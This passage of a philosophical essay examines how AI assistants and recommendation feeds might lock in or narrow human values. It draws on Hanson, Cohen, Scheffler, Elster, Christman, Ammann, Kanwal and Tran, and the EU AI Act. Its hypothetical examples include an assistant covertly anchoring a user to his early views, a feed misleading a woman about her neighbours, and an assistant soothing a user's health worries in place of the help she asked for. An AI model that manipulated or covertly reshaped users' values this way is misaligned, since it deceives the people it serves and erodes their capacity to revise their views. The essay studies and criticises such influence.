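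Values can help a society survive without being right. A society could last for centuries by treating daughters as unpaid nurses, for example. Hanson replies that lineages with maladaptive customs disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs those descendants to exist. This is a real constraint, but many unjust societies would satisfy it. Values also spread to people who aren't descended from those who first held them, as when the Quakers helped persuade other Britons to oppose slavery.

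### Drift in AI systems and in descendants

In September 2026 Hanson compared this drift with a common fear about AI. As he describes it, AI systems will eventually hold most of the power, so what they typically want matters. He thinks today's language models have values close to human ones and may be more law-abiding than most people. The worry is that these values could change later, because the values of most minds are spread over many parts and change when those parts do.

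Hanson says that this reasoning applies equally to human descendants. He argues that DNA won't keep them kind, because culture sets most of what people admire in one another. His example is the Aztecs, whose values would seem alien today. He also doesn't believe that recent changes in values followed good arguments, since nobody can point to specific arguments that changed many minds and would also have persuaded our ancestors. He concludes that the process people fear in AI could just as plausibly lead future humans to want to kill their elders. He worries more about customs that stop societies from sustaining themselves than about such hostility, which he thinks evolution discourages.

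He doesn't conclude that anyone should fix human or AI values in place. He opposes holding AI back until someone can secure its values, because he thinks the world is too badly governed for this to be a good bet. For similar reasons, he distrusts the powers that a long reflection would need.

Critics can answer that the two kinds of drift differ in speed. Human generations take decades to replace one another, and parents are around to object, whereas developers can replace a model within months. Hanson replies that anyone who worries about speed should worry just as much about emulated human minds running on fast computers, but a critic can agree and worry about both.

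Hanson thinks a society should protect variety between cultures, along with some pressure that favours the workable ones, rather than any particular value. His argument therefore counts against homogenisation. If an assistant gives every town the same advice about ageing parents, no neighbouring town is left whose different customs might have shown that the advice was bad. Anchoring each resident to their own past views is harder to judge, because it slows both drift and useful adjustment. It also wouldn't restore the variety Hanson wants, because residents who each hold to a different opinion have no shared custom that could succeed or fail.

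He likes none of the remedies he considers, and they might not be enough. Splitting the world into small, insular groups would restore variety but would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. More poverty, war and disease would restore selection, at what he calls "obviously severe costs".

### Keeping what is already valuable

Hanson's argument gives no reason to keep a custom that people could safely replace with a better one. In *Rescuing conservatism*, by contrast, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He firmly opposed the British Conservative Party. According to Princeton University Press' *Editor's Preface* to his essays, he worked out the idea after someone proposed that his college, All Souls, accept outside funding.

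In his main argument, Cohen distinguished a valuable thing from the value in it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, treating the first as a mere container for beauty. Cohen also argued that people have personal ties to particular things, and that they should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

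Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the essays, writes the bias as an extra amount $\Delta(x)$ that counts in favour of an existing thing $x$. A rival $y$ should replace it only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x).$$

If $x$ is worth 100 and the bias is 15, people should turn down a replacement worth 110 and accept one worth 120. Bader points out an odd consequence of wrongly accepting the one worth 110. The bias then favours it, so people should no longer replace it with the one worth 120, which they should have chosen in the first place. As with Arthur's competing technologies, the outcome depends on the order of events.

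Cohen wrote about colleges, artworks and relationships rather than standards of judgement. A weekly meal shared by three generations of a family could plausibly count as a valuable thing in his sense. The belief that children owe their parents such meals is less likely to count, since people should presumably keep a belief only if it is right.

Cohen's view implies that an optimisation system could do wrong even while improving someone's life. Suppose a feed draws a man away from the town's brass band, which he has followed since boyhood, towards something he enjoys slightly more. Cohen could object that this particular attachment mattered in itself. A feed optimised for clicks would draw the man away even if he enjoyed the new interest less.

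Once the exchange has happened, though, the bias favours the replacement. Nebel imagines that All Souls changes radically, becoming a Christian rock record label among other things, and then has a chance to change back. A bias towards existing things gives some reason to keep the record label, if it has any value, and no reason to restore the college. Likewise, if assistants replaced the town's varied customs with one decent custom, Cohen's principle would favour keeping the new custom. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports that Cohen accepted this implication for restored things but saw it as a shortcoming.

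Quigley's own version rests on people's attachment to the things that make up their lives, which makes losing those things painful. This attachment fades slowly after a loss, so people have a strong reason to restore a custom soon after they lose it, but that reason weakens over time. Quigley thinks being attached in this way is justified, because someone who is always looking for improvements may never enjoy what they have, but that people can take it too far, as when someone puts up with serious faults in a marriage. If he is right, a town that regrets what its feeds have done to its customs should act while people still miss the old customs.

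Some of Cohen's cases may not require a bias toward existing value. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) observes that a thing's history can be part of its value. The town's old almshouse might be worth more than a better-equipped replacement because of the people who lived there, so anyone who simply wanted the most value would keep it.

### Tradition as inherited experience

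In "The Normativity of Tradition", which the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler* excerpts at length, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks why anyone should do something because it is traditional. That people did it before is not a reason by itself, because then there would be a reason to repeat everything anyone has ever done. But if the reason is the principles behind the tradition, those principles also apply to outsiders, and the tradition seems to add nothing.

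Scheffler lists twelve considerations that he thinks escape this dilemma. Some are practical. Habits save people from deliberating each time, and an old practice may contain more experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime. Others depend on the tradition already existing. For example, a woman may cook her late mother's dishes for her father each Sunday out of loyalty to her mother, who cared about the meal. Scheffler also thinks people are "homeless in time", since they can't return to a year as they can to a house. Doing what earlier generations did, and expecting later ones to do it too, partly makes up for this.

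These considerations explain why people follow traditions, but Kumar (2018) points out in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* that Scheffler leaves open whether traditional reasons are ever binding. Kumar adds that new situations often have no counterpart in the past, so old experience helps only as far as it fits. A custom of caring for parents at home, formed when most died within months of falling ill, may be a poor guide to ten years of dementia. Scheffler himself calls past practice a "defeasible guide", and in earlier work he holds that people are free to leave the traditions they grew up in.

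Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom later conservatives took as their model, valued inherited experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* describes his view that institutions contain practical wisdom that nobody could fully put into words, so reformers should change them cautiously and watch the results. He also thought that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself. Critics often object that this outlook gives people no way to tell which customs are worth conserving.

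Burke's defence of inherited experience does not easily extend to systems that learn from past behaviour. A language model compresses what a great many people wrote, and in that respect it resembles what Burke defended. But much of the wisdom he had in mind lies in what people do without being able to explain it, and little of that gets into text. People also improve customs by living under them for years, suffering from their faults and correcting them, whereas clicks and ratings record momentary choices and first impressions. Where a feedback loop has formed, wide agreement is no longer evidence that many people reached the same view through their own experience.

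### Putting principles beyond amendment

Burke's cautious reform offers little protection against a government that uses its power of reform to abolish that power. In March 1933, with Communist members under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament passed an act that allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament's consent. The act had the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for amendments.

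The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, which took effect in 1949, was designed to prevent a future dictator from coming to power. Two-thirds majorities in both houses can amend most of it. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the division of the country into states and the states' part in making federal law.

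As in MacAskill's lock-in paradox, the fixed core is meant to keep the rest open to revision. If voters abolish elections, the next generation may have no lawful way to bring them back. A rule against abolishing elections takes one option away from every generation, but it can leave later generations with more options overall.

Human dignity fits this reasoning less neatly, because it is a value in its own right as well as a condition of free argument. By protecting it, the drafters partly locked in a value. Judges can still reinterpret the principle. In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a life sentence respects human dignity only if the prisoner keeps a real chance of release. Article 146 also provides that the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, although lawyers dispute whether the new one would have to keep the protected principles.

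Such clauses give only limited protection against narrowing. If assistants gradually led most voters to favour giving up elections, Article 79(3) would still prohibit abolishing them. But it would not stop people who vote and speak freely from all coming to think alike because they ask the same assistant.

### Values that these arguments might have protected

Lawmakers have also used entrenchment to protect slavery. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would affect its protection of the slave trade. By early March 1861, both houses of Congress had approved an amendment to permanently bar any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began in April, and only a few states ratified the proposed amendment.

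The other arguments could also have supported leaving slavery alone in 1787. Slavery was ancient and widespread, slaveholding families were attached to their way of life, and the abolitionists were the sort of activists whom Hanson associates with drift. A member of Parliament could have made a respectable speech from these points.

Cohen could reply that his bias covers only things that are valuable, and that slavery wasn't. This is true, but it helps only people who already judge the custom correctly, and many slaveholders didn't. Cohen also left open a question Bader raises, whether people should have a matching bias against existing things that are bad. If so, they could have reason to replace a bad custom with a slightly worse one, and then that one with something worse again. If not, Cohen needs to explain why the bias applies only to good things.

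Scheffler has a better reply. As Kumar describes his position, people may give special weight to their own traditions only if they don't infringe the interests of humanity in general. This test doesn't depend on how fond people are of a custom, although slaveholders could evade it by refusing to count the people they enslaved as part of humanity.

A Burkean could reply that caution allows gradual reform. Burke himself drafted a plan around 1780 to regulate the slave trade and gradually end slavery. But enslaved people would have suffered from the delay, with no say in how long it lasted. Hanson's position is weaker here, since slave societies survived for thousands of years and selection alone might never have removed them. He doesn't claim, however, that whatever survives is morally right.

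An entrenched principle is much easier to defend if those who bear its costs can speak and organise against it. The amendment of 1861 would have put slavery beyond the reach of Congress while the people who suffered most from it had no vote. Articles 1 and 20 of the Basic Law protect people who want to complain, including about the Basic Law itself.

Past errors don't support change in general, either. In 1933 Germany abandoned a constitution only fourteen years old for something far worse. The examples count strongly against letting custom block all reform, though neither Cohen nor Scheffler wanted that. They are compatible with asking reformers for good reasons, provided that we ask for less when the existing custom does more harm.

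### Steadiness with and without reasons

Scheffler remarks that traditions "are not simply intergenerational chains of replicated behavior", because they stand for something that their followers can make their own. A record of behaviour may not show whether someone has done so. Suppose a woman who nursed two parents and her nephew have both held the same view of a child's duty for thirty years. They would give the same answers to a survey, even if he held the view because his assistant stored what he said at twenty-five and has advised him on that basis ever since.

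The aunt and the assistant would respond differently if the grounds for the view changed. The aunt believes in taking parents in because her own were frightened among strangers. If she met old people who were happier in a good care home than they had been with their children, she might change her view, depending on what she made of them. In the DeepMind model, the pull on her nephew depends only on how far his values have moved from the assistant's record and how much influence the assistant has. It is equally strong whether his values moved because he watched his father suffer at home or because he had a bad week.

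The difference is one of degree. The aunt acts mostly from habit, as nearly everyone does, and may not think about her reasons for years at a time. People can also choose a mechanism for good reasons. Suppose the nephew tells his assistant to hold him to visiting his father every Sunday, because he knows he makes excuses when he is tired. On some Sundays the rule will work against what he wants, as he intended. But he knows about the rule, his sister can tell him it is a bad one, and he can cancel it after thinking it over. If the assistant had instead inferred the rule from his early messages and applied it without telling him, he might never learn about it and so never have the chance to cancel it.

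## The case for protecting how values are formed

Some philosophers think that what deserves protection is the right way of forming values, rather than change or stability for its own sake. Suppose an aunt and her nephew have held the same view about ageing parents for thirty years. She holds it because of what happened to her own parents, while he still holds it because his assistant has kept it in place. Judged only by whether their values changed, the two would be doing equally well or equally badly, but these philosophers would worry about the nephew and not the aunt. It is hard to define the right way of forming values without just approving of whatever produces the values one already likes.

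### Wanting only what is available

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book he first published in 1983, he points out that by this measure the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The preface to the book's 2016 edition considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapted without end. Anything we did would then satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

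Suppose a town has no care home, and a daughter who gave up her job to nurse her father tells the council that she never cared much for the job. If the council takes her answer as a sign that nobody needs a care home, it is using a result of not having one as evidence against building one.

Elster doesn't object to every adjustment of this kind. A man whose bad knees stop him running may decide to learn to love swimming. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it compatible with directing one's own life, but he has trouble saying how it differs from what the fox does, since both fit their wants to their options. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fault in the fox's change is covert influence, meaning influence that explains a person's preference only as long as it stays hidden from them. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because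 they were out of reach, he could no longer sincerely reject them for their sourness. The swimmer knows why he is changing what he wants, and knowing this doesn't undermine the change. Colburn doesn't think the fault can be just that the fox's change was unconscious, because hunger and tiredness also produce wants that nobody decided to have.

Colburn borrows another case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. A viewer who learns about the trick may find other reasons to want ice cream or come to see the want as a nuisance. Either way, she no longer sincerely holds a preference that the trick alone explains.

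A recommendation feed's influence is covert if it depends on the user not knowing why the feed chose what it showed. Suppose a woman thinks that most families in her town take their parents in, because nearly every article in her feed describes a family that did. If she learned that the feed had merely followed her own early clicks, the articles could no longer support her view, so the influence was covert. Suppose instead that a detailed account of life on a dementia ward changed her mind. She could learn exactly why the feed had picked that article and still find it convincing. Covert influence also doesn't have to be intended, since a feed that nobody built to persuade could still mislead the woman about her neighbours.

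### When others may override a preference

If people stop wanting something only because they can't have it, perhaps they should be given it anyway. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and notes that for centuries many people have preferred not to grant women many of them. Nussbaum's book chapter of the same title describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it. After she left, she came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity and spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

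Nussbaum's approach overrides less than it might seem to. A law against domestic violence protects women who would never have asked for such a law, but it doesn't force them to leave their husbands. Similarly, the council could build a care home despite the daughter's answer, and she could still nurse her father herself.

The philosopher Serene Khader worries more about outsiders who misjudge other people's preferences and ways of life. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* reports that she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that work against flourishing, and might be given up after people examine it and experience better conditions. She rejects Elster's view that such preferences are irrational and unconscious. A woman who risks HIV rather than anger the husband who supports her may be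 rationally trading one danger against another. Outsiders may mistake the best of someone's bad options for what she really wants, or mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader therefore thinks public institutions should work out what needs to change together with the people concerned, starting from only a vague idea of flourishing.

Her approach would serve the council well, since the council could offer the daughter a subsidised place for her father and ask her again. But Khader admits, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that people who don't want to flourish are a difficult case for her. The review objects to her claim that people with adaptive preferences are no less autonomous than others. She supports this claim partly by showing that calling them less autonomous leads to disrespectful policies, but that doesn't show the description is false.

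Nussbaum and Khader both judge preferences partly by their content, so they need some account of a good life. This lets them criticise a harmful value even in someone who is happy with it. But a town council that judged values by their content would have to take sides when residents disagree about what a good life includes, for example about what children owe their parents. Judging values by how they arise might avoid this.

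### A value's history

One common account defines autonomy by a person's internal psychology. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described it as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and to accept or change them in light of higher-order values. Colburn describes a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her that a wife should obey. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If her higher-order wish has authority, she should suppress her reluctance, even though it seems to be the part of her that her upbringing didn't shape.

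John Christman's article *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) focuses instead on how a person's desires developed. On his account, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their reflection on that development must be minimally rational, free of self-deception and uninhibited. By the same test, a value is a person's own if they would not reject the way it arose once they saw it clearly.

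The nephew would probably fail this test. If he found out that his assistant had spent thirty years repeating his own early opinion to him as advice, he might well object, even if he still thought the opinion was right. The aunt would not object when she looked back on her parents' fear among strangers.

People can also acquire good values in bad ways. A man whose father bullied him into practising the piano may hate how it happened and love playing. Christman's condition seems to imply that this love isn't his own, which is hard to believe of someone who has played every evening for forty years. Colburn's discussion of the ice cream suggests a repair. Once the man knows what his father did and plays for reasons he can now give, the bullying no longer fully explains why he values music, because his later reflection is also part of the value's history.

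A harder problem is that an upbringing can teach people to approve of that upbringing. The wife in Friedman's example might look back on her whole childhood with gratitude. Christman can answer that the same childhood inhibited her reflection, so her verdict doesn't count. This answer works only if someone can identify the inhibition without relying on her verdict or on a prior belief that obedience is bad. An observer could check whether she was free to talk to people who disagreed, whether she had lived on her own, and what her family would do to her if she changed her mind. If she passed all these checks and still valued obedience, her verdict would be harder to dismiss, and on this view it would be wrong to dismiss it.

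### Values that nobody can judge in advance

These tests assess values that someone already has, but people also have to decide whether to acquire new ones. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what people care about in ways they can't foresee. Her fanciful example is a chance to become a vampire, which all the vampires recommend while saying that nobody can understand what it is like beforehand. Her realistic example is having a child. A person can't compare the options by imagining them, and the testimony of those who went ahead is hard to use because the experience changed the standards they judge it by. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

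Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people seldom acquire values in a single leap. Someone who takes a class in classical music because she hopes to appreciate it doesn't yet value the music as her teacher does. She dimly senses that it has value, and as she works at listening, she sees that value more clearly and corrects her earlier idea of what she was after. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because they rest on a value she expects to understand better later. On this account, a person can work to acquire a value, and have reasons for doing so, even though she couldn't have fully justified the effort at the start.

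The son who moved his father into the spare room may have been doing this. He suspected that living with a frail parent had some worth he couldn't see from outside, and over eight months he found out what it was. An assistant that judged everything by his preferences in the first week would have told him to stop, because by those preferences the arrangement was a disaster. But people can also be wrong to follow an inkling. Someone who joins a cult may sense something valuable in it, work hard at seeing it, and come to see the cult as valuable.

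Richard Pettigrew offers a method for such decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves a little like members of a group, and recommends the option that scores highest on a weighted average of their values. Suppose the woman whose father had a stroke is choosing between taking him in and paying for his care, and her selves would score the options out of 10 as follows.

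| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self if she chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take her father in | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Pay for care | 8 | 6 | 6 |

With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, taking him in scores $0.2 + 2.4 + 2.7 = 5.3$ and paying scores 6.2. If the present and future weights are swapped, taking him in scores 6.8 and paying still scores 6.2. With the past weight fixed at 0.1, taking him in scores higher once the future weight exceeds 0.48. Pettigrew thinks past selves deserve some weight, partly because later selves benefit from their sacrifices. Otherwise he leaves people considerable freedom to choose their weights, so the method mainly shows what the decision depends on. It also requires all the selves to be scored on one scale, and comparing scores between selves is no easier than comparing them between people.

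The method alone doesn't protect anyone from manipulation. Suppose an app could leave the woman delighted never to see her father again. Her past and present selves would score neglecting him at 1, but her future self would score it at 10. With the larger weight on the future, neglect earns $0.1 + 0.3 + 6 = 6.4$, which beats paying for good care. She could give less weight to a future self that an app had manufactured, but she would be doing so because of how that self came about, and the weights themselves can't justify that choice.

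### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that human values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how they change. Designers should therefore avoid systems that cause illegitimate change or prevent legitimate change. The second requirement covers anchoring, which rules against manipulation usually ignore.

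Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies. She compares several people who come to love jazz. One is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong with the second case. Ammann thinks the difference is how far each person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way.

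This handles the cult case better than Callard's account does, since a recruit may have a genuine inkling but be unable to leave. In Ammann's third case, a recommendation feed shows many jazz videos to a person with no particular interest in jazz, who becomes obsessed. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't choose how their interests changed, and the operator cared more about holding their attention than teaching them about music. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, which seems right, though a designer would want more guidance.

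Requiring that a person be able to stop may be too strict. A man who checks into a clinic to end his drinking may agree beforehand that nobody should let him out for a month, and few would call his later sobriety illegitimate. It may matter more that he understood the commitment and that it ends. Ammann accepts that her view has a different kind of drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone opposed to war, because the people affected would have had no part in the change. She thinks that dropping the requirement that people take part would risk much worse.

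### Five constraints on influence

Kanwal and Tran try to turn such ideas into rules for a system's behaviour, an approach they call Constructive Alignment. They think a system can't leave people's preferences alone, so they propose that it should raise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing while staying within five limits on how it may change that person.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
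| Inner coherence | The system must not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow |
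| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it must preserve their options |

The notation extends that of Carroll and colleagues. At time $t$ the person has preferences $\theta_t$ and faces a decision in context $s_t$, which includes the state of the world and what she believes about it. A trajectory $\tau$ is the history from the start to a final time $T$, including the system's actions and the design of the interface. Kanwal and Tran list the interface separately because designers and institutions choose it, whereas the system learns its actions.

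For inner coherence, let $D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t)$ measure how strongly the layers of a person's preferences disagree about what to do. The constraint limits the total over time:

$$D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_0, s_0) + \gamma\, D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_1, s_1) + \dots + \gamma^T D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_T, s_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can give distant conflicts less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the amount of conflict allowed. Suppose that one Sunday, when the woman is tired, her momentary wants favour staying at home with probability 0.8, while her values favour visiting her father with probability 0.8. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely opposed ones. In this case it is about 0.28. With $\gamma = 1$, ten such Sundays give a total conflict of about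 2.8.

The system could reduce this total by making visits easier, for instance by arranging a lift, or by wearing down her belief that she ought to visit until her values no longer conflicted with her tiredness. Either would bring the divergence to zero. People also often discover through inner conflict that something is wrong with their values. The son whose sister asked why only daughters should do the nursing felt torn for a while before he changed his mind. Under a strict limit on inner conflict, her question would count as a harm.

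The formula for reflective endorsement is shorter:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ is high when the person, judging by her final preferences $\theta_T$, thinks some readily available change to the history would have been better. Kanwal and Tran leave its exact form open. One simple version is regret, the difference between the best available history and the actual one by her final standards:

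$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) = \max_{\tau'} \big[\,U_{\theta_T}(\tau') - U_{\theta_T}(\tau)\,\big],$$

where $U_{\theta_T}$ scores a history by those standards and $\tau'$ ranges over the available histories, including $\tau$ itself.

### Why later approval can't detect lock-in

A person judges her history with a system by standards which that history helped produce. If the system fixes her values so thoroughly that she regards her life with it as the best available, her regret is zero, which satisfies the constraint however small the tolerance. Carroll and colleagues open with such a case, in which Alice asks her assistant to keep her eating healthily. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

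The constraint can even favour lock-in over good help, because the more open a person's mind remains, the more likely she is to find fault with her own past. Suppose two women have each been advised by an assistant for ten years. One assistant kept raising objections, and its user now thinks she should have visited her father more often, which she regrets at 5 on some scale. The other locked in its user's early view that fortnightly visits were plenty, and she regrets nothing. If the tolerance is 3, the constraint rules out the first assistant and admits the second.

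Reflective endorsement in the fuller philosophical sense requires informed thought, but this formula accepts whatever the person thinks at time $T$. Adding that requirement would expose lock-in that depends on ignorance, but it would be less effective at exposing lock-in in a person who knows all the facts and can no longer take any objection seriously. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. If the period begins after the values have set, this doesn't help. If it begins before the system has any influence, the person's early self can veto changes that she would have been right to welcome, which brings back anchoring.

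The other constraints help, but each leaves a gap. Bounded influence is the most promising on paper. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The distance $d$ must stay below a limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget $B$. This would stop a system from quickly converting someone to a view she would not otherwise have reached. But the formula compares averages. Suppose that, left alone, the woman would be equally likely to end up favouring home care (+1) or paid care (−1), and could still change her mind afterwards. Her expected position is 0. If a system instead tossed a coin at the same moment and permanently fixed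 her view at +1 or −1, her expected position would also be 0. The measured influence would be zero at every step, even though she could no longer change her mind.

Lasting improvement also uses up the budget in the same way as lasting damage. If one good conversation permanently moves someone 0.5 away from the baseline, it uses 0.5 of the budget at every later step, and a budget of 10 runs out after twenty steps. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing course reflects addiction or discrimination.

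The feed that gave the woman a false impression of her neighbours would violate epistemic integrity. But epistemic integrity requires only that her factual errors not grow. An assistant that never mentions an alternative can meet that requirement by leaving her errors as they were, and a person can be locked into a value without holding any false factual beliefs.

Empowerment under uncertainty comes closest to addressing the problem, because Kanwal and Tran say that a system should not narrow a person's "evaluative or epistemic flexibility" while it remains quite uncertain about her objectives. They state this constraint in words but give no inequality for it. The constraint also weakens when she needs it most, because as her values harden, her behaviour becomes more consistent and the system becomes more certain of what she wants.

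Together the constraints would block lock-in that is sudden, relies on falsehoods or takes people far from where they were heading. But a system that worked slowly, used no falsehoods and kept people near their expected course could still lock in their values while satisfying all the written formulas. None of the formulas directly measures a person's capacity to revise their values, which lock-in destroys. A more direct constraint would require that someone who meets a good objection be at least as likely to reconsider as they would have been without the system. Developers could estimate this by having some volunteers go without the assistant for a few months, then presenting all the volunteers with the same arguments. They would still have to decide which objections are good, or at least use several from people who disagree with one another.

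Kanwal and Tran don't present their list as complete or uniquely correct. They say that designers who allow for preference change need further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements, and that the formulas are meant to make those commitments explicit. They also think requirements should grow with a system's influence, so far less would be required of a tool someone uses twice a year than of an assistant they consult every evening.

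### What the law protects

If people have a claim on how their values form, society owes them more than voluntary good design by companies. Human rights law already contains something close to this claim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to have or adopt a belief of their choice. The European Convention on Human Rights adds a freedom to change one's religion or belief. Governments may limit how people act on their beliefs in some circumstances, but not which beliefs they hold.

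This right is strong, but its scope is vague because courts have rarely had to decide what counts as interfering with thought itself. In 2021 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed, proposed that it includes freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts and requires states to provide an environment in which people can think freely. This leaves open which alterations are impermissible, the question that Christman, Colburn and Ammann are trying to answer. Human rights treaties also primarily bind states, so a resident complaining about a private company would usually have to argue that the state had failed to protect her.

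The European Union's AI Act applies to companies directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort, or are meant to distort, people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

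The ban would cover a digital version of the cinema's ice cream trick if the trick did enough harm. It is less clear whether it covers feeds that nobody designed to manipulate. The article covers effects as well as aims, so nobody need have intended the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to use the technique. A recommender may learn by trial and error that frightening articles about care homes keep worried daughters reading, without anyone at the company having the idea. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban includes systems that picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a judge could read "purposefully" more narrowly.

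Even on the broad reading, the ban would not cover most narrowing. A feed that shows people more of what they clicked on involves no hidden signals or false statements. The ban also depends on identifiable decisions and harms, while values tend to shift gradually over years. For example, the nephew visits his father every Sunday, as he would have done anyway, and nobody could identify a decision that his assistant distorted.

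Widening the ban to all influence on values would be a mistake, since it would cover novels, sermons and good teachers. The view more naturally supports other duties. Colburn's test suggests telling people about influences that would stop working if they knew about them, such as by showing the woman what share of families in the town actually take a parent in. Ammann's test suggests letting users see, correct and erase what an assistant has inferred about them. Neither measure helps much if people click past the notice. Adaptive preferences also arise when options are missing, whoever or whatever gives the advice, so a town that cares how its residents form their values has reason to fund a care home as well as regulate software.

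### No upbringing is free of influence

Critics can object that nobody forms their values independently, so if influence makes a value less one's own, then no value is anyone's own. Children, for example, learn what they owe their parents from those same parents, years before they can assess reasons and without being asked for their consent.

Colburn answers that independence is the absence of influences that stop people from deciding for themselves, and that only opponents of autonomy would define it as the absence of all influence. For example, parents can teach their daughter that children should look after the old. She can later learn exactly how and why they taught her this and still believe it, and their influence explains her belief just as well once she knows about it.

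The objection is stronger if we consider that upbringing also shapes the standards by which people judge it. Children raised to prize debate will probably approve of that upbringing as adults, but those raised to prize obedience may approve of theirs too. The Amish are a difficult case. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which leaves the young with fewer other lives to choose from. Yet the Amish baptise only people old enough to decide, and most of their young people choose to join. Reasonable people will disagree about how much schooling and contact with outsiders a person needs before that choice is her own.

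The view is therefore not neutral. It gives weight to people's authority over their own values, and a family that thinks duty to parents should never depend on a child's judgement will reasonably feel that it conflicts with their beliefs. But they can still teach the duty with full conviction, provided that their daughter also gets to know adults who see it differently and won't lose her home if she comes to agree with those adults.

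Ordinary upbringing usually meets this condition without anyone planning it. Parents disagree with each other and with the neighbours, tire of repeating themselves, and have less say as their children grow up. An assistant that the whole town shares from childhood onwards has none of these limits unless somebody builds them in.

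## Whether narrowing is happening

Narrowing could happen in steps. AI systems might produce a narrow range of outputs, and the people who use them might start to write alike. Their opinions might then move closer together, followed by their values, and they might eventually become slower to revise those values. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For example, everyone in a town could send a reluctant brother the same polite message and still disagree about what he owes. Researchers have studied model outputs in great detail but have done little work on values and almost none on people's readiness to revise them.

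### What the models produce

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 questions with no single right answer that people had put to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to 25 language models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between pairs of answers, with a maximum of 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

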